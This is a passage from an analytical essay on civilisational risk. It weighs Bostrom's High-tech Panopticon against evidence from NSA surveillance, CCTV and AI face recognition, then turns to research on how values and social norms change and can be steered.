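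The American federal government has preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord under which each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That displeasure may matter a good deal to a firm that wants government contracts, but it could disappear if the president changed his mind or left office. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks. The agreement lets them warn each other, as the superpowers could by hotline from 1963, but gives neither a way to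 check what the other is building.

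## Surveillance and preventive policing against individuals

Governments have much more power over individuals inside their borders than over one another, because they can use the police. Bostrom thinks even good police would be far too weak to deal with a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a few people acting alone can devastate civilisation. Police mostly investigate crimes after they happen. A country can survive the murders they fail to prevent, but not if the failure rate stayed the same and every murderer could destroy a city.

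### Why milder measures fall short

Governments usually discourage crime by threatening punishment. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out an attack anyway, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. The threat would not deter these people even if they were certain to be caught.

He gives no data for the figure, but aviation offers a rough comparison. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing himself and 149 others. Investigators have blamed pilots for a handful of similar crashes since the 1990s, though some airlines and governments dispute the findings. There are only a few hundred thousand airline pilots, and employers check them more carefully than most workers. One in a million therefore looks like a cautious estimate of the share of people who would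 kill hundreds of strangers, though the share who would kill a million is harder to estimate.

Secrecy fails if even one person who disagrees with it publishes the information. In 1979 Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, an American magazine, on how hydrogen bombs work, because he thought secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment from criticism. The US government went to court to stop him and gave up after a newspaper printed similar information. The article did little harm, since only a state could build the bomb, but with "easy nukes" one such article would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Attempts at secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom suggests that the debate over whether to publish certain bird flu research drew more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have.

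Guarding materials would not stop "easy nukes". Vetting people is more useful, at least while a technology requires a laboratory and unusual skill. After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, the government tightened its checks on staff who handle dangerous pathogens. Bostrom points out that an attacker could look for a country with laxer rules, and that the checks focus on samples, although information and techniques increasingly matter more. Vetting can also miss an insider. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years. He died before he could be tried, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

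### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom therefore imagines a system that would stop attackers during their preparations. He calls it the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could look into any cell without the inmates knowing when he was watching. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, an Orwellian name Bostrom chose as a reminder of how a state could use the device. The tag has cameras and microphones that point in several directions. It sends encrypted video and sound to a data centre, where software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

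If something looks suspicious, the software passes the recording to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors, such as most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other software and human supervisors watch the officers. In another version, 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymous recording, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten of the citizens think it needs investigating.

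Encryption would not protect an attacker from this system, because the cameras would record what people typed and read. But the police would need time to act and a recognisable sign that an attack was being prepared. They would have almost no chance of arriving in time to stop someone who could assemble a bomb from glass, metal and a battery in two minutes. A person who spent months growing a pathogen would give them many chances to intervene, but might look like any other biologist. Bostrom acknowledges both difficulties and still thinks that a state making full use of existing technology could deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

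The system would also have to cover every country if a single release of a pathogen could kill billions. Bostrom compares a state that refused to join, even on the grounds that its constitution protected privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. The strongest form of policing therefore requires the kind of authority over states that the 1946 plan failed to create.

Bostrom wants the system ready in advance because a laboratory might publish a result and, a week later, a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill. A government could build the system early and keep most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", which would be dangerous even if nobody intended to use it. He suggests that several independent bodies should have to approve the system's use, and that each official should receive only the information a task requires.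 An airport sniffer dog works in a similar way, detecting explosives without revealing what else is in the suitcase.

He adds that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. This is reasonable, since frightened governments tend to neglect safeguards. However, a system on standby would have had little practice. Even if the cameras were ready, nobody could test whether the software recognised the dangerous method until it became known.

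### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the world for less than 1 per cent of world output. The $140 is an assumption, because he does not work out what the tags, data centres and staff would cost.

The percentage also depends on how one measures output. When he published the article in 2019, covering 7.7 billion people at $140 each would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world output at market exchange rates, which was about $88 trillion. At purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poor countries, output was about $135 trillion and the cost 0.8 per cent. His claim therefore held only at purchasing power parity. By 2025 output at market rates had grown to roughly $115 trillion, partly through inflation, and covering 8.2 billion people at $140 each would have cost almost exactly 1 per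 cent of it.

Purchasing power parity is a fair measure of local officers' wages, but a camera or a computer chip costs much the same everywhere. One camera sending a modest million bits a second produces nearly four terabytes of video a year, and each tag would have several cameras. In 2019, $140 was roughly half of annual output per person in Burundi, so rich countries would have had to pay for much of the system.

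Bostrom expects the system to save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes. This is not absurd, since the United States spends more than 1 per cent of its output on police, courts and prisons, but the tags would have to replace most of that spending.

### How many attackers someone would have to stop

Bostrom thinks that reducing the number of people who want to attack would achieve little, even if a government did it far more successfully than any programme has so far. He argues that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a hundred million or everyone, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely.

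Suppose that the number of attackers needed is between one and a million, with an equal chance of falling in each of the six powers of ten. If there are *A* willing attackers, the chance that there are enough of them is log₁₀(*A*) ÷ 6. With a million attackers, disaster is certain. With half a million, the chance is 5.7 ÷ 6, or 95 per cent, so halving the number of attackers lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points. If the range covers only three powers of ten, from one to a thousand, halving the number from a thousand to 500 lowers the risk by 10 points. These results match Bostrom's guess of 5 or 10 per cent.

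The same reasoning applies to policing, although Bostrom does not extend it that far. Arresting half the attackers has the same effect as persuading half of them to give up.

| Share of attackers stopped, by any means | Points removed over six powers of ten | Points removed over three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 17 | 33 |
| 99% | 33 | 67 |
| 99.9% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9999% | 100 | 100 |

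A police force that stopped 99 out of 100 attackers would be exceptionally good, but over a range of six powers of ten it would still leave two-thirds of the risk. This calculation assumes that the police are as likely to catch a skilled attacker as a clumsy one, that nobody replaces the attackers they catch, and that the damage from separate attacks adds up. If skilled attackers escape more often, the police would reduce the risk by less than 33 percentage points.

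The table starts with just enough attackers to make disaster certain. Bostrom's other figures imply many more. One person in a million is 8,000 people worldwide. If each could kill a million, about 1,200 of them would be enough to kill 15 per cent of humanity, his threshold for devastation, so halving their number to 4,000 would still not prevent it. But many would-be attackers would probably fail, so the number who succeeded would be closer to the range where reductions help.

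This is a good argument against relying on persuasion alone, but it also counts against policing that is not nearly perfect. The case for policing has to be that a technical system could reach 99.99 per cent or better, while no known method of changing people's minds could. The two approaches can also reinforce each other. After the police have stopped 99 per cent of attackers, halving the number of attackers removes another 5 points, as long as some risk remains. Ćirković worries that surveillance would radicalise people. By the same calculation, if it doubled the number of willing attackers, it would cancel 5 of the 33 points gained by such effective policing.

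### False alarms

A police force this thorough would also accuse many innocent people. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter, or 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and the system detects them all. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter.

Bostrom thinks that once a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To achieve that ratio, the system could wrongly flag only one in 10,000 innocent people, and even then 800,000 innocent people would go to prison.

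These rates apply to each person over the whole period, not to each check. If the software ran a new check on everyone each day and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag 800,000 innocent people a day. To keep the number of false flags to 800,000 a year, it could make only one such mistake in about 3.65 million checks.

A false alarm in the Panopticon would not necessarily lead to prison, because an officer first watches the recording and perhaps asks a question. If the software flagged 8 million innocent people and officers cleared 99 per cent of them, 80,000 would remain, or ten innocent people for each plotter. Officers could clear that many only if they did not repeat the software's mistakes. But if the software flagged a hobbyist for mixing chemicals, an officer might also think the hobbyist looked dangerous.

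Bostrom mentions a partial version of the scheme, in which the state would fit tags only to people on a list "of heightened concern". If the list held 8 million people, including every plotter, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would flag only about one innocent person for each plotter. But if the list missed one plotter in ten, even perfect monitoring would reduce the risk by only 17 percentage points over six powers of ten. A government can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before it acts, but it will then miss more attackers, and Type-1 vulnerabilities allow few misses.

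### What surveillance has achieved

No government has run a system like the Panopticon against an easily made weapon of mass destruction. The closest evidence is about terrorism, and it comes mainly from American officials with access to secret files. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting the records of nearly all calls handled by certain telephone companies. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. Starting from a suspicious number, analysts could look up its contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the last step would reach a million numbers.

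Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then investigated it. Its chairman, David Medine, told Congress that the programme had shown "only minimal value" (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Mostly they supplied further leads about known suspects, often duplicating the FBI's work, or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. Two of the board's five members disagreed with some of the analysis.

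Peter Bergen and colleagues at the New America Foundation, a think tank, reached a similar result in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014). They examined 225 people whom American prosecutors had charged with terrorism or who had died in jihadist plots, and found that bulk telephone records had helped to start at most 1.8 per cent of the cases. Informants, tips from families and communities, and other ordinary methods had started most of the cases. The tips support the case for cultural change, since relatives and neighbours call the police only if they disapprove of the violence and trust the police enough to report it.

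In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a narrower programme, under which the NSA had to ask companies for records connected with a particular suspect. The NSA still received 434 million records in 2018, covering more than 19 million phone numbers, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The programme produced only 15 intelligence reports between 2015 and 2019, and the FBI learned something new from just two. Elliot Setzer (2020) reports in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* that the FBI vetted a person after one of these two and took no further action, and opened an investigation after the other. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because of compliance problems. The Board attributed some of the poor results to changes in technology.

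Surveillance under another American law, known as Section 702, has a better record. The NSA uses it to read the messages of chosen foreigners abroad, and so also collects messages from Americans who write to them. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reports that a majority of the board concluded in 2023 that Section 702 made the country safer but seriously intruded on privacy. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (2023), a campaign group, the board also saw little justification for the nearly 5 million searches for information on Americans that the FBI had made from 2019 to 2022. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports another favourable review that April, when the board had one member instead of five.

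The comparison suggests that choosing targets well matters more than collecting records on everyone. The comparison is imperfect because Section 702 also gives analysts the content of messages, and outsiders cannot check the secret successes. Poor results from telephone records also do not prove that cameras worn round everyone's neck would fail, since the cameras would show what people were making.

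More information helps only if someone acts on it in time. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, one of Bostrom's examples of a group that sought weapons of mass destruction, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Police had found traces of sarin by-products near its compound the previous year and were planning a raid when the cult attacked.

The effects of surveillance on ordinary crime are easier to measure. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019), by Eric Piza and colleagues, reviewed forty years of studies and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no clear effect on violent crime. Cameras worked better when someone was actively watching the screens.

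Better identification can have a stronger effect. In *The Effects of DNA Databases on the Deterrence and Detection of Offenders* (2021), Anne Sofie Tegner Anker, Jennifer Doleac and Rasmus Landersø studied Denmark's 2005 decision to add many more suspects to its DNA register, and found that registration cut reoffending within a year by up to 42 per cent. These results support Bostrom's claim that the Panopticon would reduce ordinary crime. They are weaker evidence that it would stop the apocalyptic residual, because the offenders who stopped after registration were afraid of being caught, and the apocalyptic residual may not be.

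### What AI had changed by 2026

The main limit on older systems was human attention, because cameras produce far more video than people can watch. AI has removed much of this limit for the narrow task of finding a known face. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported 10 false alerts and more than 900 arrests. That is a false-alarm rate of about 0.0003 per cent, roughly a thirtieth of the rate needed for a ratio of 100 to one. But the software compared faces with a list of people the police already wanted, so it could not pick out a future mass murderer who had never come to their attention.

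Recognising a dangerous activity has proved harder. France tested software on public cameras around the 2024 Paris Olympics, and an official committee reported in January 2025 that it did fairly well at detecting people or vehicles in forbidden areas. On the national railway, however, 62 per cent of its 270 alerts for abandoned objects were false, and only 21 were worth acting on. The early stages of a biological attack are much harder to define than an unattended bag.

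By 2025 general-purpose AI models could also search video for an event that a user described in ordinary words, whereas older software usually needed training on many labelled examples. This partly answers the objection that a standby system could not recognise a newly discovered method, since officials could describe the method to it. They would have to do this without revealing to others how to carry out the method, and even a plausible description would not guarantee an error rate as low as one in millions of checks.

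AI can also combine records that companies already hold, such as locations, purchases and messages, though even the combined records do not reveal who intends to kill. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance, and warned that AI could assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Anthropic was in a contract dispute and so was not a neutral source, but its warning fits Bostrom's expectation that societies might drift towards near-total surveillance because each step was convenient.

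### Failures that no attacker causes

Even perfect policing would not prevent civilisation from collapsing without an attack. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that harmless inventions can become dangerous as they accumulate. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some animals, and could often borrow from neighbours if something failed. A modern farm may depend on satellites, computer chips, distant servers and hired specialists, and one fault can affect thousands of farms at once.

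The risk grows with the number of parts, as it did with the number of laboratories that could make a dangerous organism. If a system needs all of its 100 parts, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the system has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. Duplicates reduce the danger only if they do not share a weakness. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan closed a pigment factory, carmakers learned that their various paint suppliers all bought a pigment there.

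Manheim thinks companies will spend too little on preventing such failures, because a bankrupt company does not pay for the damage its collapse does to others. Moderate precautions may make matters worse. If they prevent small breakdowns, people will keep building larger and more closely connected systems until one fails and older technology can no longer replace it. He hypothesizes that if technology develops indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He concludes that neither preventive policing nor making people's motives more alike reduces this risk. Restricting some technologies and global governance might, but he mainly recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient.

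He acknowledges that the hypothesis fails if any of several assumptions is false, for instance if new technologies come to favour robustness in every critical system. But he underrates the protection that connections provide. A region whose harvest fails can now buy food from elsewhere, and famines kill far fewer people than they did a century ago. His examples show that serious failures happen without malice, but not that total collapse is nearly inevitable.

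The argument also applies to the Panopticon itself, which would make public safety depend on one enormous network. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. A similar fault in the tags could leave every police force without surveillance at once. Manheim's conclusion about policing is too broad where sabotage is possible, because fewer attackers are needed to cause a disaster when the electricity grid is fragile.

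Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. With these, it would take more attackers to cause a catastrophe, and nobody would have to identify the attackers. If better ventilation and vaccines cut the deaths from each attack to a tenth, they would lower the risk by 17 percentage points over a range of six powers of ten, as much as stopping nine out of ten attackers.

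### Citizens who watch the watchers

The science-fiction writer David Brin proposed a different kind of surveillance two decades before the Panopticon. *The Transparent Society* (1998) describes two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police see the pictures, while in the other any citizen can look through any camera, for example to check what is round the corner when walking home at night. The second city has no cameras in many indoor places, but it does have them in police headquarters. Brin thought cameras would spread whatever the law said, and that privacy rules would mainly stop ordinary people from using them. He wanted citizens to hold the powerful to account by watching them in return.

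The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that watching each other does not make people equal. A police officer who learns your name can search police records and arrest you, while you can do little with his. Evidence on whether recording the police makes them more accountable is mixed. In Washington, David Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned body cameras among about 2,200 officers and reported in 2019 that the cameras had no clear effect on the use of force or on complaints. But the police controlled those recordings. When a teenage bystander filmed the killing of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020, her video contradicted the first police account and helped convict the officer.

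Brin's city is particularly vulnerable to Type-1 attacks. An attacker can build the weapon indoors if homes remain private, but if everyone can look into everyone's kitchen, thousands of people may learn how to build it from the first person who tries. Citizens could more safely watch the monitoring stations instead, to see how often officers intervened, against whom and on what grounds, while the most dangerous recordings stayed closed. But citizens would need those recordings to judge whether a secret arrest had been justified.

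## How values change and whether they can be steered

Police and cameras can stop people from acting on their desires but do little to change those desires. Desires change mostly without anyone planning it. Social scientists have the longest records of a slow process in which older people die and younger people with a different upbringing replace them.

### Generations

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed the leading theory of this process in 1971 and developed it in *The Silent Revolution* (1977). He assumed that people care most about what is scarce, so anyone short of food or safety will put these first. He also assumed that people form their basic priorities before adulthood and mostly keep them. If both assumptions are right, a country that becomes rich and peaceful will change its values only decades later, as people who grew up secure come to outnumber those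 who did not. Brooks gave a similar explanation for the unrest of the time in *Technology and Values*, a 1972 talk he gave as Harvard's dean of engineering. Young Americans had grown up with television, suburban affluence and much wider access to education. He thought one could argue that values had recently changed faster than technology.

Inglehart measured values by asking people to choose the two most important aims for their country from a list of four: keeping order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. He called people who chose order and prices "materialists", people who chose a say in government and free speech "postmaterialists", and everyone else "mixed". In his first surveys, in six Western European countries, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among the oldest people, while the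 two groups were about equal in size among the youngest adults.

Inglehart and his colleagues tested whether young people were simply idealistic and would grow out of it. They followed people born in the same years through later surveys and found that they did not become steadily more materialist with age. The answers did swing in the short term, because more people chose "fighting rising prices" when prices were rising fast. In 1999, Harold Clarke and colleagues showed that the wording also mattered, because more people counted as materialists when the item on prices was replaced with one on creating jobs.

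Christian Welzel, a German political scientist who worked with Inglehart, uses a broader measure. In *Freedom Rising* (2013) he defines "emancipative values" as those that favour free choice and equal opportunities, and measures them with twelve survey questions in four groups:

- Autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and whether they should learn obedience.
- Choice: whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality can be justified.
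- Equality: whether women have the same claim as men to jobs, university education and political leadership.
- Voice: whether free speech and a say in government, at work and in the community should be priorities.

Each group gives a score between 0 and 1, and the index is the average of the four. Someone who scores 0.7 on autonomy, 0.5 on choice, 1 on equality and 0.4 on voice has an index of 0.65. Welzel thinks these values spread because people with money, schooling and useful contacts can do more with freedom, and so come to want it more. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods objected in 2016 that the questions formed a coherent measure only in a few rich democracies. If they are right, the same score may mean different things in Sweden and Pakistan. Welzel and Inglehart answered that the national averages still correlate with democracy and other factors, as the theory predicts.

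Suppose 70 per cent of people entering adulthood hold a value, 30 per cent of those dying hold it, and adult life lasts 60 years. If every year's group is the same size, generational change replaces one-sixtieth of adults each year and raises the share who hold the value by (70 − 30) ÷ 60, or about 0.7 percentage points. At that rate, a rise of 20 points takes 30 years, but the rate holds only while the gap between those entering adulthood and those dying stays at 40 points. If support rises evenly from the oldest group to the youngest and then stops rising among new adults, the gap narrows as groups with more support reach old age, and the share rises by only 15 points in the first 30 years.

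Opinion can move faster when adults change their minds. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021, or about 1.7 points a year. Assuming an adult life of 60 years, generational replacement alone could have caused this rise only if every new adult had supported same-sex marriage and nobody who died had. But this case seems unusual. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) examined surveys that questioned the same Americans several times, and found that on most subjects people who changed their answers tended to return to their original ones.

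The theory has some support outside the West. *Rethinking modernization and value change in China* used surveys from 2007, 2012 and 2018, and found that Chinese generations formed after the market reforms held more emancipative moral values than older ones. The younger generations also had higher moral standards, which counts against the common complaint that the reforms brought moral decline.

Thirty years may be too long for a civilisation facing a new technology. A generation's formative experience is also hard to arrange in advance, and Inglehart's theory implies that a long period of insecurity would shift values back.

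### Tipping a convention

Many norms last because each person expects everyone else to keep them. People who privately dislike such a norm may still follow it, so the norm can look solid for decades and then collapse in a few years. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler explain in VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change* that researchers can't use historical data on such collapses to identify a model that would predict the next one. Researchers have therefore turned to experiments.

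Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, created small conventions in order to overturn them. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members of each group at random and showed both people the same picture of a face. Each typed a name for the face, and both earned money if the two names matched and lost some if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing or how large it was, but every group soon settled on one name.

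The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 per cent, and an average of only 6 per cent of ordinary members were using the new name by the end. In the other five they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of ordinary members switched. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent of its group. In one of the five pairs of groups, the two groups differed by a single confederate, and most ordinary members switched only in the group with the extra one.

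A minority of this size can get its name adopted because people go by recent experience. In the researchers' model, each person remembers about twelve past meetings and uses the name that would have worked best in them. If 15 per cent of the people someone meets are confederates, the chance that more than half of that person's last twelve meetings were with confederates is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so at 25 per cent a few people switching by chance can lead many more to switch. In the model, the threshold for large populations is 24.3 per cent.

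Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25 per cent threshold to hold everywhere, and the earlier estimates they cite run from 10 to 40 per cent. Nobody in the experiment cared which name won, and no equally stubborn group defended the old one. When the researchers gave the people in their model a bias towards the existing convention, the threshold rose only slightly, but that bias is a weak stand-in for religious conviction or a financial interest. An experiment on names for faces can't support Centola's suggestion, in Research Live's *Tip the balance*, that companies could eliminate sexism from office culture "if only a few more people join the cause".

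Outside the laboratory, who takes part may matter more than how many do. Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow (2016) ran a trial in 56 New Jersey schools. In half the schools, they encouraged a randomly chosen group of pupils, well under a tenth of the school, to take a public stand against bullying and other conflict. Over the year, these schools had about 30 per cent fewer disciplinary reports of conflict than the others. The effect was stronger where the group included more pupils whom others already paid attention to.

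People can also keep following a norm that most of them no longer want. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (2021), Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler gradually changed what members of laboratory groups stood to gain, until most would have been better off under a new norm. Many groups kept the old one because the first people to leave it faced a penalty for not conforming. A model based on the size of that penalty correctly predicted in 96 per cent of cases whether a group would change. Helping members see that everyone would benefit led most groups to switch.

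In a study published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Most thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told half of them the true figure. A few months later, 16 per cent of these men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. Better information about their neighbours led to this change without the men needing new values. The method depends on hidden support that already exists, so it is promising for pollution or secrecy in laboratories, where many people may want a change they don't dare to start. It would do little to stop the few people who want to cause a disaster.

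### Competition between cultures

Norms can also spread because the groups that hold them grow while other groups break up or die out. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, review this process, which they call cultural group selection. It works better for culture than for genes because neighbouring groups can stay culturally different for a long time. If a group punishes people who break its norms, or newcomers copy the most common behaviour, migrants conform and the local norm survives.

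Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, collected anthropologists' records from New Guinea, where small groups had often fought wars, to estimate how fast cultural group selection could spread a norm. Between about 2 and 31 per cent of groups died out in each generation, depending on the region, often because the survivors scattered and joined other groups. They concluded that even at these rates a useful new norm would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through a population of groups.

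A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that 1 per cent of groups have a norm that fully protects them from dying out, that 20 per cent of the other groups die out in each generation, and that the surviving groups replace them in proportion to their own numbers. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a quarter in each generation, and the norm takes 41 generations, or about 1,000 years, to reach 99 per cent of groups. If 30 per cent die out in each generation, it takes about 650 years. A real norm would protect groups less completely, so it would spread more slowly.

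Copying changes a group faster than competition between groups does. In 1971 the anthropologist David Boyd was living in Irakia, a New Guinea village whose senior men were worried about its low prestige and poor pig production. They held a series of meetings and decided to imitate the Fore, a more successful neighbouring people, by adopting their rules and rituals for raising pigs. The village could make this change in weeks, where competition would have taken centuries, but it needed a successful neighbour to copy.

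Neither process helps much against a technology that could devastate the whole world. Selection removes bad norms by destroying the groups that hold them, which improves matters only if other groups survive to replace them.

### Are values converging?

If economic growth changed values in the same way everywhere, countries' values would probably become more alike as poorer countries grew richer. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) tested this with the World Values Survey. They took 40 questions that appeared in all seven waves from 1981 to 2022, answered by 406,185 people in 76 countries, and calculated how far apart the national averages were in each wave.

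Countries' average answers moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality can be justified, by 61 per cent on euthanasia and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. The questions that divided countries most were about personal freedom and obedience to the group. Average answers to these questions changed a great deal in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and very little in Asia and Africa. Within Europe, richer countries had more unusual values, but Jackson and Medvedev found no such link in Asia or Africa. Over the same period, the values of countries close to each other became more similar.

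| Question | Country | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can homosexuality be justified? (0 = never, 1 = always) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Can divorce be justified? (same scale) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Share naming obedience as important for children | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |

"Divergence" here covers more than one pattern. Scores in Canada and Hong Kong both rose by about half, and the gap between them widened because Canada started higher. In about 2020, Hong Kong was not far below Canada's level in 2000. Pakistan's answers on obedience moved in the opposite direction. In *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart*, the psychologist Thomas Talhelm argues against what he calls the "radiation model", the idea that modern life affects every culture in much the same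 way. Pakistan is good evidence for his view, but Hong Kong could be changing in the same way as Canada, only later.

The divergence also slowed. In the 33 countries surveyed in all three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no clear change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Everyday manners may even be moving in a common direction. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), which covers 150 norms in 90 societies with 25,422 participants, found that people have become more accepting of everyday behaviors.

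The data for the next full comparison are still coming in. The World Values Survey began its eighth wave in January 2024 and planned to finish in 2026. Interviews for the European Values Study began in the first country in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*. Some countries have published early results. The Greek research organisation diaNEOsis reports more interest in politics in 2025 than in the previous wave, but one country's results can't settle whether values around the world are still diverging.

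### Is culture drifting into harm?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks the world's cultures have become too alike, at least among elites. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that cultural evolution works only if there are enough different cultures, and enough pressure on the bad ones, to keep up with changes in the environment and random changes in culture itself. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They resisted change, and war, famine and disease eliminated the ones that worked badly. Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, people admire activists who push through large changes in norms, most elites share one culture, and cultures rarely die out.

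Hanson concludes that norms have been drifting in harmful directions for a long time. Technology and business methods avoid this because a single inventor or firm can try something new and fail, whereas a single person can't easily try out a different norm about marriage or status. His main example is low fertility, though he also mentions mental illness, drug addiction and excessive regulation. If present trends continue, he expects the population and the economy to shrink, innovation to stop, and insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every twenty years, to eventually take over.

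The Amish number about 400,000, so at that rate they would reach 8 billion in a little under 300 years. That would take more than fourteen doublings, and they would run out of farmland and have to change how they live long before then.

Hanson doesn't like any of his remedies. Dividing the world into isolated groups would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would have what he calls "obviously severe costs". He thinks AI systems might add to the competition, but only if they were free to develop their own cultures.

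Hanson writes that when a culture went wrong, its neighbours quickly replaced it, but in their New Guinea research Soltis and colleagues estimated that this would take many centuries, even where groups often died out. Peasant societies could therefore have kept harmful norms for dozens of generations. Hanson could answer that their surroundings also changed slowly. But then competition did not have to steer culture very strongly in the past, and its weakness today is less of a change.

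Low fertility may result from strong selection among ideas rather than, as Hanson argues, weak selection among cultures. The wish for a small family can spread through schools and television, as it did in Brazil, even if the people who hold it have few children. If so, more competition between cultures would not necessarily raise fertility. The survey evidence also does not connect low fertility closely with Western values. Fertility is well below replacement in Iran, and Hanson acknowledges in *World Value Drift* that the new differences in values don't seem to have much to do with fertility.

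In the same post, Hanson calls the growing differences between countries "mildly good news" but thinks there is still far too little variety. A reader asked, "Too low for what outcome?" The question is fair because Hanson gives no figure for how much variety would be enough, and without one nobody can tell whether the danger is rising or falling.

Some critics doubt that competition between groups was ever the main force shaping culture. A reader of *Cultural Network Structure* disputed Hanson's statement that most scholars of cultural evolution treat group competition as a key force. The anthropologist Manvir Singh argued in 2022 that people shape culture largely by keeping practices they think serve their goals, whether or not these help the group. Scholars were still debating his theory in July 2026, and some suggested that both processes operate: personal choices produce the variety of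 practices that group competition acts on.

Others ask why anyone should mind if present culture disappears. In the comments on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, the main answer was that a successor would probably abandon things people value in their culture, and that the fall of such a global culture would be widely destructive. One reader objected that this judges a culture by its own values. The objection does not defeat the argument, since everyone has to judge by some values, but it means that Hanson's warning is about losing what people now care about and does not provide a neutral standard of progress.

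### The case for moral enhancement

If nobody steers culture, its direction depends on upbringing, imitation and luck. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that leaving culture unsteered has become too dangerous. They think humanity needs deliberate moral enhancement, which means making people more altruistic and fair-minded, and that drugs or genetic methods should supplement education if safe ones can be found.

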